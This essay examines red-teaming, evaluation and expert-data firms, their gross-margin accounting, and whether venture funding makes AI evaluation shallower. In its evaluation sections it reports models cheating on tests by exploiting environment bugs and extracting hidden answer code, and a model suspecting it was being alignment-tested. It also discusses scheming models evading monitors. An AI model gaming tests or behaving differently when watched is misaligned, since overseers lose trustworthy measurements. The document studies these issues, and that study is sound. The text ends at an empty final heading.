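# Red-teaming and evaluation firms and the venture preference for software margins

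## What testing and expert-data firms sell, and how their gross margin is counted

Companies that build AI models or put them into products often hire outside firms to learn how the models fail. Some of these firms do red-teaming, which means attacking a model with its owner's permission to see how it breaks or how someone could misuse it. Some design bespoke evaluations, which are tests for one model, client or risk. Others supply expert data, meaning questions, answers, grading guides and judgements that paid specialists write and AI developers use to train and test models. The customers range from hospitals and banks with a new chatbot to the frontier labs, the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that develop the most capable models.

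Testing and expert-data work depends on skilled people, so a new contract usually adds wages. Many of the firms have also taken money from venture capital funds, which have long preferred software companies because selling another copy of software costs little. People in the field disagree about whether that preference discourages testing firms from examining AI systems in depth. Much of the disagreement is about gross margin, a ratio that requires considerable judgement to calculate.

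### A red-teaming job

HackerOne's *H1 AI Red Teaming (AIRT)*, a customer guide from a company that runs a network of freelance security researchers, describes a typical engagement. HackerOne and the client first spend about a week agreeing which models and systems the researchers may attack. A "solutions architect" then holds a workshop with the client's staff and turns their concerns, including the outcomes they most fear, into a test plan with success criteria. HackerOne chooses researchers from a pool of more than a thousand, based on their skills and the plan, and they attack the system for 15 or 30 days. Throughout, the architect keeps the client informed and helps judge whether ambiguous outputs count as failures. The report takes about another week, followed by advice on fixes and some retesting.

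The researchers earn bounties for what they find. For a system with some protections, HackerOne recommends at least $3,000 to $5,000 for a critical finding and $200 to $500 for a minor one. The competitive rate for a critical finding rises to $7,000 to $10,000 if other people have already tested the system thoroughly or the setup is laborious.

The pool of researchers, the severity scale, the report format and the mapping of findings onto published security frameworks carry over to the next client. The test plan mostly does not, because it is based on one client's fears about one system. The attacks are partly reusable. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, describe how OpenAI turned human findings into automatic tests for its image generator DALL-E 3. Staff took prompts written by outside red-teamers, had the language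 model GPT-4 produce many more like them, and used a GPT-4 classifier to check whether the system refused or safely rewrote each one. The company could then repeat the test quickly and cheaply.

But in that case, the client kept the reusable part. Contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) suggest this is deliberate. An outside assessor may reuse its work product for research or teaching only if the use is non-commercial and OpenAI approves any publication in advance. A testing firm that wants to build a product from what it learns on such jobs needs different terms, or must develop its attacks outside client work.

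### An expert-data job

Mercor is an expert-data start-up that recruits specialists for AI developers. When a lab wants material in a field such as medicine or investment banking, Mercor lists the work on its site, and candidates create a profile and sit a 20-minute video interview with an AI voice agent. Contrary Research, which profiles private technology companies, says the resulting network has more than 30,000 experts. Sacra, another research firm that covers private companies, says Mercor sets pay separately for each engagement, average earnings have exceeded $85 an hour, and a single project can grow to more than 5,000 contractors.

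The specialists' work varies by order. A doctor might write a difficult case, the correct answer, and a rubric, which is a list of points for grading a model's attempt. Other contractors help build reinforcement learning (RL) environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring. An AI agent practises in them through trial, error and reward, and developers can also use them to test it.

A firm can reuse its recruiting software and its roster of vetted people for the next client at almost no extra cost. It might also be able to reuse an environment, if the contract lets the firm sell it twice. But it can't reuse the doctor's hours, and if a second lab wants cases in a different specialty, the firm has to pay different doctors.

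### An evaluation of one model

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, has no venture investors, but it documents its work in unusual detail. In June 2026 it published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model (METR, 2026). OpenAI gave METR access to the final model, a version without guard rails, and the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering). It also provided a setup guide and answers to a questionnaire on risk. METR's staff ran a suite of software tasks to estimate the model's "50% time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a person would take, at which the model should succeed half the time.

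METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it counted cheating. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same setup. It exploited bugs in the test environment, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. When METR counted cheating attempts as failures, its usual rule, the estimate was about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40). Counting them as successes raised it above 270 hours, and discarding them gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400). METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and judged that the model could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI's communications and legal teams then reviewed the text. METR did not change its conclusions because of the review, but it noted that OpenAI could legally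 have blocked any that relied on non-public information.

METR runs the same task suite on one model after another so that the results can be compared. The work specific to this model was catching the cheating, deciding how to count it, and reaching a conclusion once the headline figure had failed. Consultancies also combine custom work with reusable tools. Trail of Bits, a security firm, compares a model's hacking skill with that of experts, novices and existing tools, and advertises that it looks for root causes instead of following a checklist, but it reuses its own software tools across jobs.

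Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an assessment lasting from a few weeks to a few months could cost $300,000 to $600,000, and that a longer one with deeper access could cost $1 million or more. They describe the uncertainty in these estimates as very high.

### What doubling sales costs

Cost of revenue is what a firm spends directly on delivering what it sold. For a testing firm, that means testers' pay, contractors' fees and computing. Gross profit is revenue minus cost of revenue, and gross margin is gross profit divided by revenue. Cost of revenue excludes rent, sales staff and the development of new products, so a company with a high gross margin can still lose money.

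Software has a high gross margin because a company that delivers it over the internet can add customers without adding much direct cost, as Bain Capital Ventures' *Gross Margin is a BS Metric* explains. The median for public software companies is 77%, according to OnlyCFO, a newsletter on software finance.

In a hypothetical example, a testing firm sells an engagement for $200,000. Three testers work on it for eight weeks at $4,500 each per week, for a total of $108,000. Outside experts cost $15,000 and computing costs $7,000. The cost of revenue is therefore $130,000, which leaves a gross profit of $70,000, or a gross margin of 35%.

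A second invented firm sells a software platform that customers use to run tests themselves. It has 100 customers who each pay $40,000 a year, and it spends $1 million a year on hosting and support, so its gross margin is 75%. Of that spending, $600,000 is fixed and $400,000 rises with the number of customers. Now suppose both firms double their sales.

| Invented figures | One engagement | Two engagements | Platform, 100 customers | Platform, 200 customers |
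|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $200,000 | $400,000 | $4 million | $8 million |
| Cost of revenue | $130,000 | $260,000 | $1 million | $1.4 million |
| Gross profit | $70,000 | $140,000 | $3 million | $6.6 million |
| Gross margin | 35% | 35% | 75% | 82.5% |
| Tester-weeks | 24 | 48 | none | none |

Each extra dollar of sales brings the testing firm 35 cents of gross profit and the platform 90. The testing firm must also find another 24 weeks of skilled labour, which is not readily available on demand. Its 35% margin assumes that testers are never idle between jobs. If the firm pays for 30 tester-weeks to deliver 24, and counts the idle weeks as a cost of delivery, the margin drops to 21.5%.

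The platform's gross margin leaves out the cost of the engineers who write its software. Sixteen engineers at $200,000 each would cost $3.2 million a year, more than the gross profit from 100 customers. With 200 customers, $3.4 million of gross profit would be left after paying them. A testing firm with the same $4 million in revenue would do 20 engagements a year with about ten testers and make $1.4 million of gross profit, a 35% margin. That can still be a sound business, since the firm could cover its costs from early on if it kept its overheads modest.

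Promptfoo makes software that red-teams AI applications. A developer describes the system in a short configuration file, and the software generates attacks from a library of 134 plug-ins, each a trained model that produces one class of attack. Customers pay a subscription, plus a charge for extra "probes", or requests to the system under test. Sacra points out that generating and grading attacks takes computing power, so costs rise with use and the most distinctive features earn a lower gross margin than ordinary software would. Some large customers also want professional services and installation on their own machines, which adds labour costs.

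Venture funds prefer the platform because of how they earn their returns. A fund buys minority stakes in young companies, expects many of them to fail, and relies on a very few to pay for the rest. For example, a hypothetical fund puts $5 million into each of 20 companies and has promised its backers three times their $100 million. If ten companies return nothing and nine return $10 million each, the last one has to bring in $210 million. If the fund owns a tenth of that company by then, the company must be worth $2.1 billion. A solid testing business worth $40 million would be a good result for its founders but would hardly affect the fund's returns. The fund therefore asks whether each company could become enormous within the fund's lifetime. A company that must hire for each new sale will probably get there more slowly or need more capital on the way, and each new round of capital shrinks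 the fund's share. Cheap growth eases both problems, and investors treat a high gross margin as an early sign of it.

### Same business, different margin

Because investors watch the ratio, it matters that two firms doing identical work can report very different ones.

One reason is how firms account for contractor pay. Gross revenue is everything customers pay; net revenue is what remains after the firm has paid its contractors. In another invented example, a customer pays an expert-data firm $100, of which $65 goes to the specialists and $5 to computing. Gross profit is $30 either way, but the margin is 30% on gross revenue of $100 and 86% on net revenue of $35.

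Firms may not simply choose whether to report revenue gross or net. Deloitte's *Revenue Recognition* explains that, under the US standard, a firm that controls the service before the customer receives it is a principal and books the gross amount, while a firm that only arranges for someone else to provide the service is an agent and books the net. RevenueHub (2020), a revenue accounting site, observes that the classification is unlikely to change net income but can greatly change revenue and gross profit percentage. Weinberg and Hornstein's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports $614 million for the first half of 2026, which is the amount customers spent. Contractors receive 60–70% of Mercor's gross revenue, so the company kept far less.

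The other reason is that companies subtract research and development spending after calculating gross profit, so moving wages from cost of revenue to research raises the gross margin without changing net profit. In the $200,000 engagement, a firm that booked half of its testers' pay, $54,000, as research would cut its cost of revenue to $76,000 and report a gross margin of 62% instead of 35% for the same work.

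US accounting rules exclude most of a tester's client work from research and development. KPMG's handbook *Research and development* (2025) lists among the exclusions both research done for others under contract and the adaptation of an existing capability to a customer's need as part of continuing business. But a month the same tester spends developing a new testing method for the firm itself may well count as research. Testers can do both kinds of work in the same week, and the firm's own managers fill in the timesheets. OnlyCFO's *How To "Juice" Gross Margins* describes "extreme mental gymnastics" from companies trying to justify moving expenses out of the gross margin calculation. Investors in a private start-up, who often work from unaudited figures, would do well to ask how it classifies its testers' salaries.

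Bain Capital Ventures makes a more respectable argument for treating some labour as an investment at companies that build AI applications. If human work creates a dataset that nobody else has, and each unit of output needs less human work over time, the wages resemble spending on an asset, even though accounting standards class them as a cost. A testing firm might meet these conditions if its attacks feed a growing library, but would not if its findings belong to the client, so the contract terms matter more here than the accounting.

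### What makes an evaluation deep

The closest thing to a formula for evaluation depth is the four levels of assurance that Brundage and colleagues set out for audits of frontier labs. At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks running standard dangerous-capability tests and limited red-teaming through an API, the interface that lets other software use the model. They can catch glaring problems, but they will miss abilities that take sophisticated effort to draw out, and they largely take the company's word for the rest. At the next level, the audit lasts months, includes internal logs, documents and staff interviews, and can expose a company that picked only its flattering results. The levels differ in duration, access and method. For judging a testing firm's work, it is more useful to split depth into five parts: access, skilled time, fit to the particular risk, the search for unknown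 failures, and follow-up.

An evaluator with more access to a model can notice more. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in a situation where a high score might lead its developers to remove an ability or block its release. The model still answered correctly, which would have reassured an evaluator who saw only the answers. Apollo could also read the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that in 52% of those samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected an alignment test. It found no such signs in the comparison condition.

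Skilled time also changes results. METR's software first scored GPT-5.4 at a time horizon of roughly 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after people reviewed the apparent successes and found that some came from exploiting shortcuts. Outside testers often have little time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list by miclchen that was compiled with an AI model's help and spot-checked, records three weeks of METR's work on GPT-5 but only three working days for the UK AI Security Institute with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long to develop. Calendar days are a rough measure, since they do not show how many people worked or how skilled they were.

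Biology gives the clearest example of fitting a test to a risk. A fixed exam, such as the Virology Capabilities Test from the biosecurity group SecureBio, measures what a model knows, but the worry is that a model could help an amateur do something dangerous. So for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI also asked a panel of specialists to devise biological scenarios and work through them with a version of the model that refuses nothing. The specialists scored how much the model's guidance would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves.

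Human testers can also find failures that nobody has thought to test for. When outside red-teamers tried GPT-4o's speech feature, they found that the model sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice. Ahmad and colleagues report that OpenAI then built an automatic check for departures from the approved voices. The check can catch that fault whenever it recurs, but nobody knew to write it until a tester came across the fault.

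Software has a natural advantage in follow-up. A Promptfoo customer can store a set of tests and rerun it before every release, whereas a consultant's report describes a system that may have changed within weeks. Rerunning a test does not fix the failures it finds, however, and HackerOne warns its clients that many AI safety failures call for retraining the model, so a retest may have to wait. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes another approach to follow-up. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one, and designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals whether or not anyone had a new model to release.

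## The view that investors pull firms away from in-depth evaluation

Venture investors could make a testing firm's work shallower without meaning to, if they pay much more for businesses that grow like software and founders reshape their firms to match. The case for this view starts with figures that investors have published.

### What Andreessen Horowitz told founders in 2020

Casado and Bornstein (2020) reported in *The New Business of AI (and How It's Different From Traditional Software)*, an essay for the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, that AI companies often had gross margins of 50–60%. Their benchmarks were 60–80% or more for comparable subscription software and 30–50% for services. They argued that AI companies were turning out to be a mixture of software and services.

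They gave three reasons. First, AI companies often spent 25% or more of revenue on cloud computing services. Second, many spent up to 10–15% of revenue on having people clean and label data, and some also kept staff on hand to step in when the model failed. Third, cutting one of these costs tended to raise the other, because either a person or a model had to handle every input.

The third reason was edge cases, the unusual requests and inputs that a product's designers did not plan for. In products the two investors had looked at, as much as 40–50% of the intended functionality could involve such cases. Each new customer was likely to bring data the model had never seen. Two car makers detecting defects might need substantially different training data just because they mounted their cameras in different places.

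Edge cases reduce the margins of companies that sell AI applications, but clients hire red-teaming firms to find them. Casado and Bornstein observed that each further edge case costs more to handle and matters to fewer customers. If the same is true of testing, the rarest failures are the least profitable to look for, even when they could do the most harm.

Their advice to founders only partly supports this view. They recommended sharing one model among all customers where possible, and choosing narrow problems. A testing firm that followed this advice would run much the same tests for every customer. But they also told founders to "embrace services", to plan for high variable costs, and not to leave those costs hidden in the research budget. They thought it was a mistake to assume the costs would disappear, or to force them down unnaturally. A founder could cite the essay to defend keeping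 human testers, and Andreessen Horowitz has since defended low margins at some AI companies.

The margin ranges are anecdotal, as the essay acknowledges. The AI figure came from several interviews with founders, the software figure from a selection of listed companies, and the services figure from company filings. They also date from 2020, before ChatGPT, but more recent numbers are fairly similar. The investment firm ICONIQ surveyed more than 300 executives at software companies for its *2026 State of AI Report* (2026). Gross margins on AI products were 45% in 2025, and the executives projected 53% for 2026 and 59% for 2027. For services, one comparison is NCC Group, a British security company whose consultants test clients' systems. Edison Group's *NCC Group* (2026) reports that the company's cyber security business had a gross margin of 38.4% in the half-year to March 2026, up from 35.2%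 a year earlier. That business includes more than testing, but its margin is close to the 35% in the invented engagement above.

### What a billion-dollar testing firm would need

Suppose investors value a fast-growing company at 12 times its yearly gross profit. A company worth $1 billion then needs about $83 million of gross profit a year. The table applies this to the invented testing firm and platform. The testing firm earns $8,333 per tester-week ($200,000 divided by 24) and bills 46 weeks a year for each tester.

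| Invented figures, $1 billion valuation | Testing firm | Platform |
|---|---|---|
| Gross profit needed | $83 million | $83 million |
| Gross margin | 35% | 75% |
| Revenue needed | $238 million | $111 million |
| What that revenue takes | about 620 testers | about 2,800 customers at $40,000 a year |

The fund in the earlier example needed a company worth $2.1 billion, which would require about 1,300 testers. That number is conceivable for a firm that uses freelancers, since HackerOne's pool already has more than a thousand researchers, but much harder to imagine for work that requires specialists in virology or in deceptive behaviour by models.

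The table favors the testing firm by giving both companies the same multiple, which stock markets usually do not do. NYU Stern's *Revenue Multiples by Sector (US)* (2026) puts the value of listed companies at 11.41 times sales for system and application software and 2.53 times sales for business and consumer services. Gross margins in those sectors are about 72% and 33%, according to NYU Stern's *Margins by Sector (US)* (2026). A dollar of gross profit is therefore worth about $16 at a software company and $7.60 at a services company. At those revenue multiples, the testing firm would need about $377 million of revenue and 980 testers, while the platform would need only $84 million of revenue.

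A few giant software companies probably raise these sector averages a lot. Kroll's *Global Software Sector Update* (2026) reports that the median listed subscription-software company was worth 3.3 times its expected next-year revenue, and Meritech (2026) found a similar median of 3.6 times annual recurring revenue. At a 75% margin, 3.3 times revenue is 4.4 times gross profit. To earn a multiple of 12, a company therefore has to grow quickly as well as sell software, which makes the growth forecast in its pitch more important.

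### From the pitch to the test plan

The proposed mechanism has five steps, and it can be followed through an invented firm with ten testers and $4 million in revenue.

The pull begins with the pitch. To interest a fund, the founders promise to triple revenue every year for three years, to $108 million. Doing this by hiring alone would take about 280 testers, so they promise a platform instead. Approaching a different fund may not help much. In *Venture Capital's Role in Financing Innovation*, the economists Lerner and Nanda are concerned that only a "very narrow band" of innovations suits institutional venture investors, and that relatively few investors steer a large share of the money. They were writing about technology in general, not about testing firms.

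After raising money, the firm has to decide whom to hire. On the invented figures, a tester brings in about $383,000 of revenue a year and $134,000 of gross profit. An engineer who costs $200,000 and whose work wins ten new platform customers brings in $400,000 of revenue. The platform keeps 90 cents of each extra dollar as gross profit, so she adds $360,000, or $160,000 after her salary. Ignoring the cost of selling to those ten customers, the two hires add similar profit. But her salary counts as research and development, so it does not reduce gross profit. At 12 times gross profit, her $360,000 adds $4.3 million to the firm's valuation, while the tester's $134,000 adds $1.6 million. Founders who expect to raise money again in 18 months therefore have a good reason to hire the engineer, even if they care deeply about testing.

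With fewer testers for each customer, the firm has to reuse more of its tests. Casado and Bornstein advised founders to find out before signing a deal whether the customer would need major custom work. A testing firm that follows this advice will check whether its existing tests cover a client's concerns. They probably cover a hospital that wants to know if its chatbot leaks patient records, but they don't cover a lab that wants biologists to spend two months finding out whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. The firm would probably cut back first on tailoring tests to particular risks, and then on skilled testers' time.

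The customers change as well, because the platform needs about 2,800 of them and there are only a few frontier labs. Selling expensive audits to the labs would not solve the problem. Brundage and colleagues give a rough figure of $1 million for a longer audit with deep access, and even at that price the platform company would have to sell 111 a year to reach the same revenue. Labs do spend heavily on other things, as Mercor's sales show. A testing firm that wants to grow can therefore move towards ordinary companies or towards the data and training environments that labs buy in bulk.

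In *The case for AGI safety products*, Marius Hobbhahn describes two ways a safety organization can drift from its purpose. Hobbhahn runs the testing company Apollo Research and believes that some safety products can be both useful and profitable. In one example, an organization sells safety evaluations to labs, finds that they also want capability evaluations and RL environments, and earns more from those. In another, the labs are too small a market, so the organization builds products for other businesses with no clear benefit for frontier safety. He calls this "getting pulled sideways". He also worries about motivated reasoning, including his own, because almost every decision to trade safety for profit comes with an argument that it will help safety in the end, for instance that a larger company could have a larger safety budget. He thinks such arguments are sometimes correct, which makes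 the bad ones hard to spot. His concern is notable because he is building a commercial product himself, but his examples are hypothetical.

The last step in the argument is that customers have little direct financial reason to pay for tests of rare, severe risks. A retailer loses money if its chatbot invents a refund policy, but loses nothing directly if another company's model helps a stranger make a virus. In *Should you start a for profit AI safety org*, a career adviser makes the general point that customers usually want to improve their own lives immediately and don't care whether a purchase makes the world better. If 2,800 customers want better tests for leaked data and one lab wants a panel of virologists, the product team will work on leaked data, and can keep postponing the virologists' project without anyone deciding that biological risk is unimportant.

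Each step could fail separately, and each has observable signs.

| Step | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The pitch promises software growth | Funding plans set targets for subscriptions or gross margin | Investors accept a plan with a services margin and steady hiring of testers |
| Engineers replace testers in hiring | After a funding round, job adverts shift to engineers and sales staff while testing jobs wait for people | The firm hires testers at least as fast as engineers |
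| The firm standardizes its tests | Clients with different risks get nearly the same tests, with fewer expert hours on each | Software takes over routine attacks, and testers spend the time they save on custom work |
| Ordinary companies replace frontier labs | The firm does fewer lab evaluations than before, or turns them down | Lab work grows alongside the new business |
| Rare, severe risks lose priority | The firm stops updating its tests for such risks, or loses the specialists who wrote them | The firm keeps those specialists and continues to report new kinds of failure |

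A firm can do more in-depth work even as that work's share of revenue falls. Suppose the invented firm goes from 20 in-depth engagements a year to 30, while platform sales grow to nine-tenths of its revenue. In-depth work has fallen from all of its revenue to a tenth, but the firm does 50% more of it. Supporting the view requires evidence that the amount or quality of in-depth work fell, or at least that it grew less than it would have under other owners. Outsiders can read job adverts and published reports, but they rarely see pitch documents or the hours that testers spend on each client.

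### Safety or just reliability

A product can sell well and work as advertised, and still do little for safety. A commenter replying to *The case for AGI safety products* was considering a business in safety monitors, which watch AI systems for bad behaviour, but worried that these might be tools that make AI reliable enough for commercial use. If companies are holding back on AI because it makes mistakes, a tool that catches those mistakes leads them to deploy more of it. That makes developing models more profitable, and the profits could pay for more powerful ones.

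As a test, the commenter suggested asking whether an AI company's capabilities team could have built the same thing if the company cared about safety only as far as it made money. Hobbhahn accepted that good monitors might make commercial AI more effective, but he thought they were unlikely to advance the frontier, given that hundreds of lab employees already work on that full time. He also judged the benefits much larger than the risk. Another reply described the overlap as an advantage, because companies that profit from reliable and controllable AI have a reason to pay for alignment work.

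The commenter's check is useful for testing firms, but it also flags work that matters for safety. For example, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on tests, which matters for safety but is also something a profit-minded capabilities team would want to know. The check works better on a whole product line than on a single test. If a firm sells only what such a team would have built anyway, its customers may get good value, but it is hard to see what the firm adds to the search for severe risks.

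### Weak demand, better technology and other explanations

Suppose all the supporting signs in the table turned up at a venture-backed firm. Investors might still have had little to do with it.

Customers may simply not want in-depth evaluation. Only 21% of the companies in ICONIQ's survey did proactive adversarial testing, such as red-teaming. Far more relied on feedback from users (67%) or on monitoring (63%) to catch problems. A founder with no investors at all would struggle to sell two months of expert red-teaming to most of these companies. (A founder with a pitch to make would presumably call the other 79% an untapped market.)

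NCC Group, a conventional security company, is listed on the stock market, so venture funds do not set its direction. In its *Annual report and accounts for the year ended 30 September 2025*, revenue from technical assurance, which includes penetration testing, fell 15% to £88.4 million, while revenue from managed services, which the company provides continuously, rose about 3%. This looks like the shift that critics blame on venture capital, but the comparison is imperfect because shareholders in listed companies also watch margins. Revenue from consulting and implementation, which also depends heavily on skilled staff, rose about 17%, so the company was not moving away from labour-intensive work in general. Weak demand for testing in particular seems the more likely explanation.

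Better technology could produce the same pattern. If a model can write thousands of variations on an attack for the price of the computing, even a firm owned entirely by its testers would use it and need fewer people for routine work. Standardizing tests would then be a sensible response to cheaper tools. Selection could also contribute, because funds look for founders who already want to build platforms. Venture-backed firms might therefore productize more than others even if no investor ever influenced a decision.

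The small number of cases makes this harder to settle. In *AI safety needs startups*, Mawby and Landes concede that many start-ups with a strong safety thesis will drift into capabilities work or neighbouring markets, but they think this is often healthy because it can correct a mission that was misguided from the start. In the discussion below the post, one of them said there were too few examples of safety companies abandoning their purpose to call it an established pattern. That point is fair, although both authors work to encourage such start-ups.

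Comparing venture-backed firms with independent ones that have the same customers and access to the same tools would help test this view. Timing would also help, since a shift away from in-depth evaluation that began well before a firm's first funding round is hard to attribute to investors, unless the founders were already preparing to raise money. The strongest evidence would be a firm that turned down in-depth lab work it could have staffed at a profit to put its people on its platform instead. Weak demand could not explain that choice, because the customer was ready to pay, and better technology could not explain it if software could not yet do the job.

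## The view that selling products pays for better evaluation

A testing firm with a successful product could spend the profits on deeper tests than clients or donors would pay for. In *The case for AGI safety products*, Marius Hobbhahn goes further, arguing that building the right product can itself be safety research because customers' problems expose faults that will also matter in more powerful systems. He published the argument as his company, Apollo Research, changed from a nonprofit into a business with software to sell. Apollo's record since then is short, but it is useful for checking both ideas.

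### What counts as an AGI safety product

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Hobbhahn defines an AGI safety product as one that meaningfully increases AGI safety and makes a profit. Such a product should speed up safety work in particular, make advanced AI agents safer to deploy, and have a clear reason to be expected to help with AGI-level systems. Improving it for customers should also improve the safety of the most advanced AI systems.

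The requirement that product work teach the firm about AI looks the hardest to meet. If a customer complains that a monitoring tool failed to detect an agent deleting a database, fixing the fault could teach the engineers something about agents that exceed their instructions. But a request for a better billing page may take them just as long and teach them nothing about AI.

Hobbhahn thinks five fields suit such products: evaluations, red-teaming, computer security, the monitoring and control of agents, and interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model. His examples include Irregular, Gray Swan and Apollo. He compares these fields to solar power, which depended first on university research and later on large-scale manufacturing. He argues that market feedback is now at least as useful as traditional research in some parts of AI safety. One weakness of the analogy is that buyers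 can't easily count the failures a safety monitor missed, whereas they can measure a solar panel's output with a meter.

### From common problems to extreme ones

Hobbhahn expects AI that can automate AI research to come from roughly today's methods, with large-scale training and huge amounts of reinforcement learning on ever longer tasks. If he is right, many of today's safety tools will still work on later systems, or will at least be quicker to adapt than to rebuild. For example, even if a model's private reasoning becomes unreadable, he expects agents to keep interacting with other systems for some time in English or code, which a monitor could still read. He acknowledges that his case depends heavily on this assumption and says it should not convince anyone who thinks AI safety requires a theoretical breakthrough.

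Hobbhahn also expects solutions to common problems to help with extreme ones. Many companies will pay to stop their AI from leaking secrets or being jailbroken by prompts that get it to ignore its restrictions. Far fewer need to know whether a lab's internal model is scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. He concedes that in many ways these problems do not overlap, but he sees two exceptions. Sometimes the obstacle is a missing method, and once someone has built a well-calibrated monitor, it is easy to adapt to new kinds of failure. In other cases the same protection covers both problems, such as access controls that stop both dishonest employees and misaligned models.

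The access-control example is convincing, but the monitoring example is less so. An agent that carelessly leaks a password leaves visible evidence, while a scheming model would try to hide what it did. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a list of its papers and evaluations, includes a negative result in which tests for precursors of scheming were of limited use in predicting how models would do on tests for scheming itself. That study compared tests of models, not monitoring products, but it is a good reason to check for transfer before relying on it.

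### More computing and more money

Hobbhahn believes automated safety work will need a lot of capital because its results should improve as developers spend more on computing. With more computing, an automated system could refine more test scenarios, generate more training data for monitors, or try more attacks.

Running more automated attacks can make an evaluation more likely to find a weakness. If one attack in 10,000 gets through a model's defences and the attempts are independent, 10,000 attempts have a 63% chance of finding at least one weakness, and 50,000 have a 99% chance. But if the software never generates the kind of attack that would succeed, more attempts of the same sort won't help.

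Hobbhahn says that automated pipelines still need too much human intervention to turn money into results reliably, but he projected that it would be possible to spend $10–100 million on computing for automated safety work in 2026 or 2027. Good Ventures' *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* (2023) records a $1,535,480 grant to Apollo recommended by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, which later recommended another $2,178,700 for general support. The low end of Hobbhahn's range is nearly three times these two early grants combined. He also guesses that venture capital moves faster than philanthropy on average.

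Hobbhahn estimates the size of the market by comparing it to IT security, which he puts at about 5–10% of the IT market. If AI takes over much of the economy and buyers spend a similar share on safety, the market will be enormous. A company that spends $1 million a year on AI agents would spend another $50,000 to $100,000 on keeping them safe. Hobbhahn allows that the share could be much lower if alignment turns out to be easy, or much higher if safety becomes the main obstacle to using AI. But the comparison doesn't show what kind of safety work buyers would choose. The company might spend the whole amount on protecting its own code and nothing on finding out whether a lab's next model schemes.

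Hobbhahn also thinks many parts of safety research would gain nothing from having to make a profit. He considers a product actively harmful if commercial incentives and safety diverge, because short-term profit then pulls the firm "sideways". He thinks agent monitoring is the most promising product, but says this is still unproven in practice.

### Apollo as a nonprofit

Apollo launched in May 2023, focusing on AI systems that deceive people. A year later, Apollo Research (2024) reported that it had grown from 7 to 15 full-time staff in about eight months, with money from seven philanthropic sources and two commercial contracts. It had also lost people to industry jobs because it could not make firm offers fast enough or match the salaries they expected.

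Apollo Research's *18-month update* (December 2024) describes five more hires and work with several frontier labs, but also a search for recurring seven-figure commitments from donors. Apollo had kept about nine months of funding in reserve, yet its leaders were still spending so much time on fundraising that it "meaningfully detracted" from technical work and management. Avoiding venture capital therefore does not guarantee in-depth evaluation, since applying for grants can also take leaders away from overseeing tests.

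### The 2026 conversion

In January 2026 Apollo announced that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor, which had provided its legal and financial home, and becoming a public benefit corporation. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must consider a stated public benefit as well as the shareholders' interests. Apollo Research (2026) said demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and would be hard to meet at scale as a nonprofit. It also expected frontier AI safety to become a large market and wanted to help shape it.

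Apollo set up a separate product team and said it would keep expanding its research. It raised a seed round to pay for the product work, led by the venture firm 50Y. Other investors included Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures, SAIF and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. The announcement does not include the amount raised. Philanthropy still partly funds Apollo's governance work and some of its research. The new company also bought intellectual property from the nonprofit at a price based on an outside valuation.

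Apollo reserved the third seat on its board for a "mission director" to protect its purpose, and will reserve the sixth if the board grows that large. Mission directors must be independent of the company and its funders, and they may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who was already an official adviser to Apollo in 2024. Mission directors hold only one seat of three, or two of six, so the other directors can outvote them whenever a decision needs an ordinary majority. Their influence probably comes from seeing plans early and from the embarrassment a public resignation would cause.

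Apollo had other safeguards before it converted. Under its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research generally charges market rates for evaluations, refuses payment that depends on the result, and takes no investment from organizations it evaluates. Charging market rates also brings in revenue, so evaluations may not need a subsidy from a product.

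### Watcher

Apollo introduced its product, Watcher, four weeks after announcing the conversion. Apollo Research's *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026) describes the problem Watcher addresses: companies are starting to run hundreds of AI agents, and people cannot read every line of code the agents write. One part, Watcher Live, checks a coding agent's actions as they happen and blocks dangerous ones, such as leaking a secret or publishing private code. Another part, Watcher Analyze, helps staff study current and past deployments.

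Apollo Research reports in *Announcing Watcher Live* that its tool catches 93% of high-severity failures, wrongly flags fewer than 1% of harmless actions, and adds 3–5% to the cost of running an agent. Even a false-alarm rate just under 1% could be a nuisance, since 100 agents that each take 1,000 harmless actions a day would set off nearly 1,000 false alarms daily.

Watcher clearly benefits from Apollo's research. Apollo Research's *Watcher is now self-serve* attributes the product's default settings to the company's study of tens of thousands of real agent runs and more than 40 kinds of failure. Hobbhahn's argument also requires the research to benefit from what Apollo learns through the product, and he expects customers to supply data that Apollo could not otherwise get. But Apollo also lets customers run the monitoring on their own machines, so that sensitive logs never leave their control.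 A bank would probably insist on this option, and Apollo might then learn very little from the bank's failures.

Grants have also helped pay for Apollo's work on monitoring. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists an Apollo project to build monitors that detect scheming without access to a model's internals. In that case, philanthropic money supported research close to the product, whereas on this view product sales would support the research.

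### Whether evaluation grew or shrank

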